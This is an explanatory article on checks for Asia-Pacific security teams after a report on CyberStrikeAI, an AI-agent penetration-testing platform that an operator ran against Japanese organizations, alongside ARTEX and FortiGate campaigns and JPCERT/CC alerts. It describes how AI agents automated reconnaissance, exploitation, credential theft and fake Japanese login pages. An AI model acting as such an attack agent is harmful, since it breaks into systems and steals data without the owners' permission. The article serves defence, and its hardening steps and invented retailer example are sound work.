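# Defensive checks recommended for Asia-Pacific security teams after the CyberStrikeAI report

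## What the CyberStrikeAI report found

CyberStrikeAI is an open-source tool for penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. AI agents do most of the work. An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools. In October 2026 an unknown operator used CyberStrikeAI against organizations that had not given permission, most of them in Japan, and divided the work among 44 agents. Security people call an intrusion attempt whose stages are divided among several AI agents a multi-agent attack.

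TrendAI, the enterprise security unit of Tokyo-based Trend Micro, made the CyberStrikeAI findings public on 23 October, when its researchers Joseph C Chen and Bakuei Matsukawa published Trend Micro's *ARTEXだけではない* (2026), or "Not Only ARTEX". ARTEX is a different AI penetration-testing system, which other investigators had already found on servers used against South Korean and Japanese companies. The report included advice for defenders. On 28 October, *CyberStrikeAI 44 AI Agents Target Japanese Organizations* (Jungco, 2026), published in the trade publication eSecurity Planet, recommended checks for security teams across the Asia-Pacific region.

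That advice uses several technical terms. Many intrusions begin at an internet-facing system, meaning any server, device or interface that a stranger can reach from the public internet. Common examples are edge devices, which sit at the border of a network and include firewalls, routers and VPN gateways (the machines through which staff connect from outside). The intruder may get in through a software flaw or through default credentials, the user name and password that a product ships with and that nobody changed. From the first compromised machine, the intruder usually tries to reach others in the same network, which is called lateral movement. Breakout time is the time between first access and the start of that movement. Defenders respond with containment, which means cutting off the compromised machine or account so that the intruder can go no further. They detect intrusions partly through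 indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as a network address or a file, that link activity to a known attack.

### Three servers left open

TrendAI's evidence came from three server environments that attackers had worked from and left exposed. Chen and Matsukawa analysed them and found tools, scripts, target lists, results, logs and command histories. Trend Micro calls such an environment as a whole "attack infrastructure".

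A log on an attacker's machine may include attempts that the target never noticed, which would be missing from the victim's records. But this kind of evidence is biased because it comes only from operators careless enough to leave their workspace readable. Nobody can estimate from three of them what share of the attacks on Japan resembled theirs.

The researchers sorted the cases by how much of the work AI did. They labelled the first "AI-driven" because agents handled the whole process, and the second "AI-assisted" because a person led. In the third, they found that AI gave only limited help with building tools. Across the cases, attackers were still getting in through outdated systems exposed to the internet and through misconfigured settings.

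### CyberStrikeAI and the 44 agents

According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the operator used CyberStrikeAI to turn an attack into a repeatable workflow. It started with reconnaissance (finding out what an organization has online), then moved on to finding, testing and exploiting weaknesses. Later stages covered keeping access to a compromised machine, sending it commands, copying data out and writing up the results. The tool could also generate forms and fake login pages in Japanese, so an operator with poor Japanese could still show a Japanese employee a plausible page.

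During a short period in October 2026, the operator carried out what TrendAI called "validation activity" against at least 19 identifiable organizations, at least 16 of them in Japan. The operator also targeted organizations in Taiwan and Hong Kong.

Validation is testing whether a suspected weakness is real. A scanner may wrongly flag a weakness because a server displays an old version number, when the owner has already repaired the flaw without changing the number or switched off the feature that contains it. TECH+'s *日本の組織を狙うサイバー攻撃、44のAIエージェントで偵察から情報窃取まで自動化* (2026), a Japanese press summary, describes the 19 more plainly as targets of vulnerability verification. Validating a weakness goes well beyond reconnaissance, and doing it without permission may itself be a crime, but it does not by itself mean a breach. The evidence therefore does not support the claim that 44 agents broke into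 19 organizations. The 19 still cannot assume that they were not breached, because the same platform had stages for exploitation and theft. The figure is also a minimum, as it covers only the organizations that the researchers could identify.

The count of 44 agents is also a questionable measure of danger, because it only describes how one platform divides its work. A tool with ten agents, each doing more, might be just as dangerous. The platform's reports seem more informative. Each of the 19 organizations had its own report in the same format, with an index of evidence, and TrendAI concluded that the platform had produced these through a structured process, whereas a human operator would have left ad hoc notes. If a platform automatically produces such a report for every target, adding another target takes the operator little extra work.

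### The cases with less AI in them

In the second case, a person ran the attack and used a language model to speed up planning and tool writing. The campaign lasted 24 days in August and September 2026. One intrusion began at a geographic information system, a server for maps and land data, which its owner had exposed to the internet with default credentials. The attacker took land-registry and commercial records, Windows credentials and email data, the most concrete theft in The Hacker News' account of the three cases.

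This attacker's second, newer interest was AI workflow platforms and inference services, the systems on which organizations run language models. The files pointed to an effort to get into them, apparently to obtain large amounts of model use at low cost. An attacker could steal model use from a company that has put such a platform online, even if the platform holds no customer data.

The third operation ran the longest of the three and used AI the least, only to develop tools and scripts. TrendAI judged the operator, a person or group, to be experienced, with established habits for automating work and keeping evidence organized, and estimated that they had run at least six campaigns between January and October 2026. They targeted edge devices made by Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha, along with exposed VPN equipment and WebLogic servers (Oracle's software for running business applications). They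 gained access to the edge devices through published vulnerabilities, management functions, or credentials found in configuration files.

TrendAI did not know which AI models the attackers had used or whether the attacks had hit other regions. The files contained some hints of activity beyond Taiwan and Hong Kong, as the third operator's lists of discovered WebLogic servers included organizations in the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Qatar and Colombia. The lists show that someone found these servers, but not whether they were attacked.

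TrendAI also found no evidence that the three cases share an operator. TECH+ reported that the three attacks had the Chinese language in common, but this is weak evidence of a connection because many people work in Chinese and attackers share tools freely.

### Where CyberStrikeAI came from

CyberStrikeAI was less than a year old when TrendAI wrote about it. *Tracking CyberStrikeAI Usage*, by the internet traffic monitoring company Team Cymru, dates the first entry in the tool's public code repository to 8 November 2025. The developer, who works in China under the alias Ed1s0nZ, describes it as a security testing platform that combines more than 100 existing tools under one "orchestration engine", with predefined roles for different kinds of test. Few people seem to have run it at first. Team Cymru counted 21 network addresses running it between 20 January and 26 February 2026, including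 nine in China, six in Singapore and one in Japan.

Team Cymru also assessed that the developer has some ties to the Chinese government. It cited the developer's dealings with Knownsec, a Chinese security company that reportedly works for the state. The developer had also listed online, and later removed, an award from a state-run vulnerability database. This evidence is circumstantial and concerns the developer, not the people who use the tool. The tool is open source, so anyone can download it, and the first attacker investigators linked to it was Russian-speaking and apparently motivated by money.

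That attacker's targets were FortiGate devices, firewalls made by the US company Fortinet. *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, reports that the attacker compromised more than 600 of the devices in more than 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for management interfaces left open to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords on them. A password was enough because the owners had not required a second proof of identity. Amazon's investigators saw no exploitation of any flaw in FortiGate software. The attacker took configuration files from the devices and used the credentials in them to enter internal networks. In several cases, the attacker then copied complete databases of account credentials and targeted the backup servers.

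Amazon rated this attacker's own skill as low to medium. The attacker's notes record repeated failures against systems whose owners had installed updates or closed unneeded connections, and the attacker usually left well-defended networks to look for easier ones. It is uncertain how far this applies in October, because the evidence concerns one attacker of modest skill using the models available at the start of the year.

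This campaign is connected to CyberStrikeAI, but less closely than some headlines suggested. Amazon had published a network address that the attacker used for scanning. Team Cymru looked up the address in its own scan data, found CyberStrikeAI's identifying banner on it, and saw traffic between it and FortiGate devices. These data establish that CyberStrikeAI was running on a machine the attacker worked from, but not that the attacker used it in the attacks. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that the attacker did use the tool to execute the attacks, which may be true. AWS credits much of the campaign to scripts that the attacker produced with at least two commercial language models.

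### ARTEX and the autumn's data leaks

TrendAI published its report during a run of data leaks that had already made AI-driven attacks a national subject in Japan. Companies there must report a leak of personal data to the Personal Information Protection Commission within days of discovering it. *Double Trouble* (Nippon.com Staff, 2026) states that the commission received 2,094 reports from 1 April to 16 October 2026, including 830 in the first 16 days of October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year. About 260 million records had leaked since April, more than twice Japan's population, so many people must appear in them more than once.

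The totals are based on when companies noticed and reported a leak, which can be later than the break-in, and one break-in can produce many reports. *Millions of personal records in Japan, South Korea exposed* (Sim and Teo, 2026) describes how a compromise at a single IT supplier, Scala Communications, exposed 220,000 customer records at Daiwa Securities and 100,000 at the watchmaker Citizen. The software firm SOURCENEXT lost 22.51 million records, and the travel site Skyticket lost 14.64 million. Nippon.com Staff write that AI tools are thought to be behind many of the breaches, but the Commission's figures don't sort leaks by method.

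Investigators who examined the attackers' machines found firmer evidence of AI use, in the form of a tool called ARTEX. The US security company CrowdStrike published the first report, *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), on 7 October. It describes a campaign against South Korean financial institutions in which the attacker stole data. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) dates the breaches to between late September and early October and describes ARTEX as developed in China. Unlike TrendAI, the investigators could name some of the AI involved. AsiaOne's *CrowdStrike says China-based suspect used AI tools in South Korean bank hacks* (2026) reports that the attacker also used Claude Code, the programming tool of the US company Anthropic. CrowdStrike found personal details pointing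 to a possible suspect in the Chinese province of Guangdong but could not confirm the link, according to Stanciuc's *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools* (2026).

The Japanese finding followed on 19 October. A few days earlier, the security firm GMO Cybersecurity by Ierae had suspected AI from the logs of companies that had suffered break-ins. The firm's *相次ぐ不正アクセスの攻撃元の多くがAIであることを確認* (2026), whose title says that AI was behind many of the recent intrusions, reports that it examined a server from which the attacks came and found ARTEX on it. The operator had used the server to target about 20 Japanese companies, nine of them in the same line of business, and the firm observed almost no targets outside Japan.

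The firm then searched for similar servers and found six more that used AI against mostly Japanese companies. It did not say which tool ran on these six. Each server targeted a different group of sectors. One targeted insurance and finance, another targeted education, gifts and printing, and a third targeted e-commerce. GMO Cybersecurity inferred that the attackers organize campaigns by country and industry and set up a new server for each.

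On 29 October, CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributed a campaign that used ARTEX to an espionage group. In November, JPCERT/CC, Japan's coordination centre for computer security incidents, said it had found about 1,000 servers suspected of use in AI-driven attacks, most of them hosting platforms such as ARTEX, according to The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026).

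GMO's investigation also directly linked the servers it examined to the leaks. Eight of the Japanese companies it had identified as targets had announced leaks in September or October, which GMO took as a sign that one group had caused several of them. GMO passed its information to the police. This evidence doesn't link CyberStrikeAI, a different tool on a different server, to the leaks. On that server, TrendAI counted 19 organizations whose weaknesses somebody had tested.

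## The checks Trend Micro and eSecurity Planet recommended

TrendAI concluded that AI has enlarged the attackers' workforce but "the work still consists of looking for unlocked doors", according to The Hacker News. This is fairly good news for defenders, since ordinary checks still find unlocked doors. But attackers can now try thousands of doors at once, so a forgotten server is a bigger risk than it used to be.

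The checks below are inferred from the weaknesses in TrendAI's three cases, not quoted from Trend Micro's or Jungco's advice. A team citing either of them for a particular measure would need to take it from the original text. The last check, on what an intruder can reach from a public web server, has a firmer basis because TrendAI has published separate advice on it.

| What the attackers used or sought | Where it appeared | Check |
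|---|---|---|
| Old or misconfigured public systems | Across the three cases | List every internet-facing system |
| Published vulnerabilities; exposed WebLogic servers | The long-running edge-device campaigns | Confirm that updates took effect |
| A mapping server with default credentials | The 24-day campaign led by a person | Try the factory logins |
| Management functions of Cisco, Citrix, F5 and Yamaha devices | The edge-device campaigns | Close management pages to outsiders |
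| Passwords in configuration files | The edge-device campaigns | Find and replace stored passwords |
| AI workflow platforms and inference services | The 24-day campaign | Put AI services behind a login and watch their use |
| Fake login pages in Japanese | The CyberStrikeAI platform | Make a stolen password useless |
| Windows credentials and email data, taken after entry through the mapping server | The 24-day campaign | Limit what a public server can reach |

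### Listing every internet-facing system

An inventory comes first, because a team can't update a server it has forgotten. Most companies already have a register of their equipment, but it tends to leave out machines like the one a contractor set up for a trial. Forescout, a US security vendor, also begins its advice with an inventory of every connected asset. It counted 22 million internet-exposed devices in Japan, 34% more than in 2024, though many of them may be well secured.

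The most reliable method is to build the list twice and compare the results. The inside list comes from the company's own records of the machines in each cloud account, registered domain names, firewall forwarding rules and hosting bills. For the outside list, the team scans the company's network addresses to see which ones respond and searches the certificate transparency logs, which are public records of the certificates that websites use for encrypted connections. Forgotten test sites often turn up in these logs because somebody once obtained certificates for them. A system that appears only on the outside list probably has nobody looking after it.

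Vendors sell the outside half of this work as attack surface management. According to Cloud Watch's *損保ジャパン・SOMPOリスク・TrendAIが連携、損保ジャパンのサイバー保険契約者にASMを提供* (2026), TrendAI, the insurer Sompo Japan and its sister company Sompo Risk Management arranged to offer such a service to Sompo Japan's cyber-insurance customers from 1 December. This gives TrendAI a commercial interest in companies worrying about exposed systems. Those systems may still be a real risk, but a small company can do a first pass with free tools. In early October, an anonymous security expert similarly told the Japanese IT site ＠IT that companies can take the basic measures without spending money (Tabuchi, 2026, *日本企業が「サイバー攻撃はAIのせい」にして目を背ける“本当の原因”*).

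An organization passes when every system reachable from the internet has a named owner, a reason to be public and software that its maker still supports. The team should disconnect any system without an owner from the internet, check it for signs of a break-in and then delete its data. Toshio Nawa, another specialist Tabuchi interviewed, warned that information left in disused environments leads to harm. Patching such a server would not remove that information. The team also has to repeat the comparison, perhaps weekly, because a developer can put a new server online in minutes.

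A company can pass these checks and still lose customer data through a supplier. In November 2026, the trade publication SecurityWeek reported that hackers had breached an external cloud service used by the shopping site Iris Plaza and may have exposed the data of 7.7 million customers. A scan of the shop's own addresses would probably not have revealed the problem. The list should therefore also name each supplier that holds customer data and the person to call there.

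A port scan can also miss application programming interfaces (APIs), which a phone app uses to exchange data with the company's servers. The scan shows that a server answers but doesn't show every API on it, so the app's developers have to supply that part of the list. Companies often leave an API out of their public documentation and assume that nobody will find it. Murakami (2026), in *「非公開APIだから安全」はもう通用しない AIが変える脆弱性発見の常識*, argues that this assumption no longer holds because attackers take apart the public app to reach the systems behind it.

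### Confirming that updates took effect

The team then compares the software on each listed system with the vendor's security notices, starting with the flaws that attackers are known to use. It should check the version on the machine itself, because the version number shown to outsiders can make a patched system look unpatched. A system can also be wrongly recorded as fixed if an administrator installs an update and closes the ticket without restarting the program, which then keeps running the old code.

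WebLogic needs an extra test. In many installations, its administration console and T3, Oracle's own communication protocol, share a port (a numbered entrance to a machine) with ordinary web traffic. A company that opens this port for a customer web application may also expose the console and T3 without noticing. The team should try to connect to both from outside, and neither should be reachable.

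mnemonic's *How to detect and prevent advanced web shells*, by a Norwegian security company, gives similar advice for web servers in general. It tells administrators to update the operating system as well as the web applications, switch off services and ports that nobody needs, and restrict access to administration panels. Teams easily forget the operating system when one department runs the application and another runs the machine.

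A system passes if it has no unpatched flaw that attackers are already exploiting. If an update would break an important application, the system can temporarily stay unpatched behind the firewall, but someone should record a deadline for fixing it.

This check mainly misses intruders who got in before the update. Attackers often leave a web shell, a small program on a web server that lets them send the server commands later, and patching the original flaw doesn't remove it. On any server that was exposed with a known flaw, the team should compare the files in the web folders with a clean copy of the application and explain every difference.

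Checking only internet-facing systems is also not enough. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Detect and Prevent Web Shell Malware* (2020) says that attackers also plant web shells on internal content systems and the management interfaces of network devices, contrary to a common misperception. These are often easier to compromise because their owners are slower to update them. The guidance is six years old, but most companies probably still update these systems more slowly.

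### Trying the factory logins

The mapping server in the 24-day campaign had default credentials. No update would have helped, because the software was working as its maker intended.

For every login page and database on the list, the team looks up the factory accounts in the product's manual and tries them, with the system owner's permission. It should include accounts that people tend to forget, such as those for monitoring, the database's own administrator and a supplier's remote maintenance. The tester should record the time of each attempt so the team can check afterwards whether its monitoring detected it. Specialist systems such as map servers need particular attention because they may belong to a planning or facilities department whose staff have never thought of themselves as running a server.

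All factory logins have to fail, from both inside and outside the network. Changing the password meets that standard, but it's safer to also take the login page off the public internet if nobody outside the company needs it.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents are good at exploiting this kind of weakness. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* examined seven incidents involving AI agents and found a common entry point in exposed identity and login systems, including weak credentials and badly configured single sign-on (one login for many applications). Tenable sells a product that looks for such exposures, so it has a reason to emphasize them, but Amazon's investigators reached a similar conclusion about the FortiGate campaign. A scanner that only compares version numbers would miss all of these problems.

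Testing for factory-default logins won't find a strong password that an attacker already knows. Motoki Nishio told Tabuchi that almost all the companies hit in the autumn had seen some of their credentials go on sale shortly before. This is one specialist's observation, and an earlier sale doesn't prove that the intruder used what was sold. But if he is even partly right, some of the intruders may have logged in with purchased credentials, and a second proof of identity would have stopped many of them.

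### Closing the management pages of edge devices

The configuration page of a firewall or VPN gateway does not need to be reachable from the internet, even though the device itself does. The edge-device operator in TrendAI's report got into some devices through such management functions.

The team can test this from outside the company network, using a laptop on a mobile phone connection. It tries to reach the web administration page and the remote-management services SSH, Telnet and SNMP at the public address of each device, whether made by Cisco, Citrix, F5, Yamaha or another company. None should be reachable. Even a login prompt is a failure, because a flaw in the page may let an attacker in without the password, however strong it is. Administrators can connect from a separate internal network instead.

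In a statement quoted by Cyberwarzone, CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, called the open management ports and single passwords in the FortiGate campaign "fundamental security gaps that AI helped an unsophisticated actor exploit at scale". The remark only partly fits TrendAI's cases, since the researchers thought their edge-device operator was experienced. But closing a management page hinders both experienced and unsophisticated attackers.

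The list of attacked network equipment includes Yamaha routers, which is unusual. They are common in Japanese shops and branch offices but much rarer elsewhere, so a scanner made for the world market may cover them less well. A Japanese team should check that its scanner recognizes them and, if it doesn't, read Yamaha's security notices by hand. It should also ask who maintains the routers in its branches, because the local contractor responsible for them may have left.

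The login page for VPN users stays open even on a device that passes, since staff have to reach it from home. Only prompt updates protect that page, and sometimes an update isn't enough. In 2023 attackers used a flaw in Citrix gateways to steal session tokens, the temporary passes a device issues after somebody logs in. The stolen tokens kept working after the update was installed, until the owners ended all open sessions. Ending sessions is a sensible last step after any serious repair to a VPN device, though everyone then has to log in again.

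### Finding and replacing stored passwords

An edge device's configuration file is valuable to an intruder because it may hold the administrator's password, the keys for connections to other offices and the account the device uses to look up employees in the company directory. Some devices only disguise these credentials. Cisco's older "type 7" password format, for instance, is easy to reverse with free tools.

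Attackers are looking for such files on a large scale. Most of the suspected attack servers JPCERT/CC reported in November hosted tools that searched for weaknesses and stole configuration files, according to The Straits Times.

The team first searches shared drives, email and support tickets for backups of device configurations, which collect there. It then looks for the settings files of web applications by requesting the usual file names from outside and by running a secret scanner, a program that recognizes passwords and access keys in text, over the company's code. A common mistake is to leave a file called .env, which often contains the database password, in a publicly accessible folder on the web server.

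Somebody may already have copied these files, so the team has to replace every password and key it finds as well as delete the files. It should close the route to the files first, or an intruder can come back and read the new passwords in the same place.

Credentials can also leak when a company has handled its own files correctly. NTT Security describes FortiBleed, a large-scale leak of login credentials for Fortinet products in June 2026. JPCERT/CC and its US counterpart, CISA, issued warnings. An owner who updated a FortiGate but kept the old passwords would still have been vulnerable to anyone who had the leaked ones.

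The check passes if a login with the old password fails. Some passwords have to remain in a file because the device cannot work without them. The team should limit those accounts to the minimum rights they need. For example, an account that looks up employees in a directory needs read access but not administrator rights.

This work will always miss some copies. The same password may also be in use on a system nobody thought of, and administrators who replace passwords often forget private keys and certificates, which can be just as useful to an intruder.

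### Putting AI services behind a login

An exposed AI service often holds credentials for other systems, so an intruder can do more harm than just using its models, which is apparently what the attacker in the 24-day campaign wanted. Darktrace's *When AI infrastructure becomes part of the attack surface* gives the example of AI gateways such as LiteLLM, which pass requests from a company's applications to various models and keep credentials, model access and cloud permissions in one place. Darktrace, which sells security software, argues that companies should treat these systems as part of their critical attack surface.

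Some owners have left AI services completely open. Chroma is a database in which AI applications look up documents. In May 2025, Trend Micro found over 200 Chroma servers that let anybody read their data without logging in, and another 300 that were exposed but protected. The year before, it had found about 240 exposed servers in all. These figures cover only one product and are a year and a half old, but companies have been adding AI tools quickly since. TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem* reports more than 6,000 AI-related vulnerabilities since 2018, with a record number of new ones in 2025.

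AI tools are hard to find because a marketing or research team may have installed one without telling IT. The security team can ask each department what it uses, then check cloud and credit-card bills for payments to model providers. It can also scan for the default ports of common tools: 11434 for Ollama, which runs models on a company's own machine; 7860 for the workflow tool Langflow; and 8000 for Chroma. The team then sends each service it finds a harmless request, such as one for the list of available models, from outside the network and without logging in.

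The service passes if it refuses access and each access key has a spending limit and an owner who can explain last month's use. If the service was open, the team should restrict it, update it and then replace every key it held, for the same reason as with configuration files.

Updates matter here too, because attackers can exploit some flaws to bypass a login page. Tenable lists an attacker it calls JADEPUFFER, who used a known flaw in Langflow for automated extortion of database owners. The flaw let attackers run code on the server without logging in. Trend Micro warned that an exploit could give attackers access to the data on a protected Chroma server, and perhaps to the rest of the machine.

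An attacker who has copied a key can use it directly with the model provider. The requests bypass the company's systems, so no scan or server log will show them. They appear only in the provider's usage records, which someone at the company has to read. This check does not cover keys that employees have pasted into code or keep in personal accounts.

### Making a stolen password useless

There is less evidence for this weakness than for the others. The Hacker News and TECH+ both describe CyberStrikeAI's fake Japanese login pages as a capability, but neither reports that an employee typed a password into one. Still, the advice many companies have given their staff, to recognize a fake by its clumsy Japanese, no longer works.

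A code from a phone doesn't stop phishing, because the operator of a fake page can ask for the code too and enter it on the real site within seconds. Passkeys and hardware security keys tie each login to the genuine site's address, so an employee on a fake page has nothing to hand over.

The team therefore lists the logins for email, VPN, cloud accounts and administration, and records which still accept a password alone or with a typed code. The list has to include fallback methods, because a company may issue passkeys to everyone but still let people click "try another way" and type a code, which an attacker can still exploit.

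A security team learns more from a phishing exercise by measuring how long the first employee takes to report the page, and whether the report reaches someone who can block the address, than by counting clicks, since somebody will always click. The certificate transparency logs are useful here too, because a new certificate for a name very like the company's may belong to a fake page.

Administrators and anyone with remote access should not be able to log in with anything they can type, such as a password. Other users may have to switch later. The check doesn't protect a shop's customers, who will keep using passwords for years. It also won't stop malware that steals a session after a proper login, or a caller who persuades the help desk to reset an account.

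### Limiting what a public server can reach

The attacker who entered through the mapping server also took Windows credentials and email data. A mapping server has little need for either, so the damage depended on what the attacker could reach from it.

TrendAI says its incident responders had recently investigated several similar attacks on public web servers and databases, which is presumably why it published its advice. TrendAI's *Deep Research* notes that an intrusion into a public web server leads to harm in the databases and other systems behind it, and groups the advice under three aims: dealing with vulnerabilities, limiting the damage, and detecting and recovering from an intrusion. The same collection counts 607 security incidents that Japanese organizations disclosed from January to September 2026, more than the 594 in all of 2025.

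To check the second of those aims, a member of the team logs in to the public server and tries to connect from it to the file server, the Windows directory, the mail system and an arbitrary internet address. If the server is well separated, almost all of these attempts fail, and only the connections the application needs work. mnemonic recommends putting web servers in a separate network zone and logging the traffic that crosses its boundary. This makes it easier to notice an intruder who tries to tunnel through from that zone.

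The database account should also be restricted to reading and changing the tables that the site uses. Many web applications connect as the database's administrator because this was convenient during development.

Even with perfect separation, an intruder who controls an application can do whatever the application is allowed to do. An online shop's application has to read customers' orders, so the intruder can read them too. The company can limit how many records one request may return, but the surest protection is to store less data, for example by deleting old orders once they are no longer needed for legal or accounting purposes.

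### An invented example: three finds at a retailer

The following example uses an invented retailer with an online shop, 30 stores and an IT team of four. Retail is a realistic choice because three of the six additional attack servers that GMO Cybersecurity found were aimed mainly at retail distribution or e-commerce.

On a Tuesday morning the team compares its inside and outside lists and finds three problems.

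- A test server from 2023 is still online. It runs an old copy of the shop, with that year's customer database and the factory administrator password. Nobody uses it.
- The VPN device has current software, but its management page answers from the internet. Its configuration contains the password of the account with which it looks up employees in the Windows directory. Years ago somebody gave that account full administrator rights to get it working.
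- The marketing department has an AI workflow tool that writes product descriptions. It is open to the internet without a login, and it stores a model provider's access key and the password to the product database.

The team considers how quickly it can block outside access to each of these and what each step would interrupt. A ranking by known software flaws would include only the test server, because the VPN device is up to date and an attacker can get into a tool its owner has left open without exploiting a flaw.

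The team starts by blocking outside access to all three, which takes about half an hour. It blocks the test server first because that server holds customer data behind a password anyone can look up, and because blocking it inconveniences nobody. The AI tool remains available from the office, so marketing can keep using it. On the VPN device, the team closes only the management page and leaves the staff connections running.

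The team isolates the test server but leaves it running, since a shutdown would erase its memory. The memory and logs may show whether somebody took the customer data. The team also copies the server's disk. It saves the logs from the VPN device and the AI tool too, because small devices often overwrite their logs within days.

The team then replaces the credentials. It starts with the directory account because that account can access every Windows machine in the company. The team limits the account to read-only rights and changes its password. If it did this before closing the management page, an intruder could read the new password from the same configuration. It next replaces the VPN device's own passwords and keys, then ends all open sessions, which disconnects everyone working from home.

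The model provider's key and the product database password are next. Cancelling the key takes a minute, and someone would have done it already if anyone were free. It has to wait behind the directory account because a stolen key costs money, whereas a stolen directory account could let an attacker take over the retailer's whole network.

In the afternoon the team looks for signs of an earlier break-in. The directory account has logged in only from the VPN device, as it should. But the model provider's records show heavy use of the key every night for nine days, from an address that nobody recognizes.

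The team is now handling an intrusion rather than a cleanup. Whoever took the key could probably also read the database password stored beside it. The team checks what that database account could access and finds customer orders as well as products. It calls in outside investigators and the company's lawyer the same day. The retailer must report even a likely leak of personal data within days, so waiting for proof could make it miss the deadline.

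The test server had been online for about three years, but its logs go back only 30 days. Although the logs contain nothing suspicious, the retailer has to tell its lawyer that it can't determine whether anyone copied the old customer database.

The team makes repairs last. Once the investigators have their copy, the team deletes the test server rather than updating it, because nobody uses it. It reinstalls the AI tool from scratch behind a login, with a new key that has a monthly spending limit and a database account that can read only products. It also sets the VPN device to require a second proof of identity from every user. Future test servers will have an expiry date and a named owner.

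If the directory account had logged in from an unfamiliar machine, the team would instead have shut down the VPN device at once and left the remote staff without access, before dealing with the other two. An intruder with full administrator rights can create new accounts faster than four people can change passwords.

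## What authorities in Japan and the region told organizations to do

Japanese authorities had warned about some of the invented retailer's mistakes two weeks before TrendAI published its report. Between 7 and 13 October, nine Japanese agencies and expert centres issued alerts for businesses. The National Cybersecurity Office (NCO) links to the alerts on its *サイバー対応特設サイト*, a web page that also lists help desks. The NCO is part of the Cabinet Secretariat and coordinates the government's work against cyberattacks.

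A small company without time to read all nine alerts could start with JPCERT/CC's alert of 8 October, which includes traces to search for, and then read a longer notice that the NCO issued on 5 November for managers as well as IT staff.

### JPCERT/CC's alert of 8 October

JPCERT/CC's *直近で相次いでいる国内組織における不正アクセスに関する注意喚起* (2026) covers break-ins that leaked large amounts of personal data, but not ordinary ransomware. JPCERT/CC described its information as limited and fragmentary, and cautioned that not every incident involved the methods it listed. It found no single flaw behind the leaks. A day later, the government's IT promotion agency, IPA, reached a similar view in *不正アクセスによる漏えい等の事案を踏まえ、速やかに実施すべき対策等について* (2026), which traces the break-ins to exposed applications and compromised accounts rather than to a particular product.

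JPCERT/CC's alert first described three types of attack, labelled A to C. JPCERT/CC revised it on 9 and 23 October, and Akinai (2026) reports in *JPCERT/CC、AI侵入試験ツールを悪用した攻撃を追加 相次ぐ不正アクセスの注意喚起* that it covered five types by the second revision. JPCERT/CC listed six countermeasures for APIs and seven for systems in general, but did not assign them to the attack types. The last column of the table is therefore an inference, as are the traces for types A and D.

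| Type | What the attackers do | What to look for | Countermeasures that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: known weaknesses | Scan each target for published flaws, or try to fetch settings and backup files | Requests for such files, or for products the company does not run | Install updates; take unneeded functions off the internet |
| B: app APIs | Take apart a public phone app, then attack the server behind it | New accounts or changed user rights that nobody in the company can explain; requests from scripting tools | Check permissions on every API; limit the number of requests; let tokens expire |
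| C: Metabase | Exploit a flaw in this data analysis tool | "Metabase-GHSA-vwf4/2.0" in the server logs | Update Metabase; close it to outsiders |
| D: web shells further in | Plant a web shell on an application server behind the public web server | Unexplained new files on application servers | Limit lateral movement from the web server |
| E: AI penetration-testing platforms | Search public web applications and update servers for weaknesses | Connections from nine addresses in the alert | As for type A |

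In type B, the attacker takes apart the public phone app to find the addresses of the APIs behind it, and sometimes a key, then sends the server requests that the app itself would not send. JPCERT/CC had received several reports of these attacks. The attackers gave accounts more rights, created new accounts, or sent malformed tokens (a token is the string that identifies a user after login) to see how the server's response changed. They also worked out account details through "blind" database queries, in which the server never displays the data but its responses show whether each guess is right. In some cases they used API keys stolen from another system.

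JPCERT/CC published five network addresses for type B, along with examples of the User-Agent, the name a program gives itself when it connects to a server. Two of the examples are curl and python-requests, common tools for sending requests from a script. Plenty of legitimate monitoring software uses them too, but an API that exists only for a phone app should receive few requests from either, so any in its logs are worth checking.

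JPCERT/CC added in the October update that attackers had also copied the genuine app's User-Agent, so a search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no attack took place. A better sign of an attack might be behaviour no customer would show, such as one account requesting the details of thousands of people.

JPCERT/CC first warned about the Metabase flaw (type C) on 14 August, but attackers used the addresses it lists from early August to early September. Even an owner who updated on the day of the warning should search logs from the start of August. The odd User-Agent in the table makes this fairly easy. "GHSA" is the prefix GitHub gives its security advisories, so somebody apparently named the attack script after the flaw.

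JPCERT/CC's recommended countermeasures include separate limits for logins, password resets, text messages and searches, as well as a general limit on requests. A general limit loose enough for ordinary browsing may still allow thousands of password guesses a day.

It also suggests blocking foreign connections to services that only people in one region use. This takes little effort but will stop only some attackers. JPCERT/CC later saw connections through residential proxies, which pass traffic through household internet lines, so an attacker who rents a line in Osaka looks like a local customer.

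JPCERT/CC twice reminded readers to check systems not meant for public use, such as staff management systems and tools for analysing business data. Some of the leaks came from these systems. Their owners may have skipped the precautions they took for the main website, even though both can hold the same data.

### The AI tools added on 23 October

JPCERT/CC added type E on the day TrendAI published its report. It had confirmed attempted attacks that used AI penetration-testing platforms, including Cairn, CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. This supports TrendAI's account that attackers were using CyberStrikeAI, although the two organizations may have had some of the same information. JPCERT/CC called the activity attempted attacks, so its update is not further evidence of breaches.

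The methods in type E are almost the same as those in type A, so a company defends itself with the same updates and closed pages.

The new target is WSUS, Microsoft's software for distributing Windows updates within an organization. A WSUS server connects to many of the organization's machines, which makes it a valuable foothold for attackers. Most networks have no reason to expose it to the internet. The team can test from outside the network that the default WSUS ports, 8530 and 8531, are unreachable. The team should also confirm that the server has Microsoft's October 2025 emergency update, which fixed a flaw that let attackers run code on WSUS servers without logging in.

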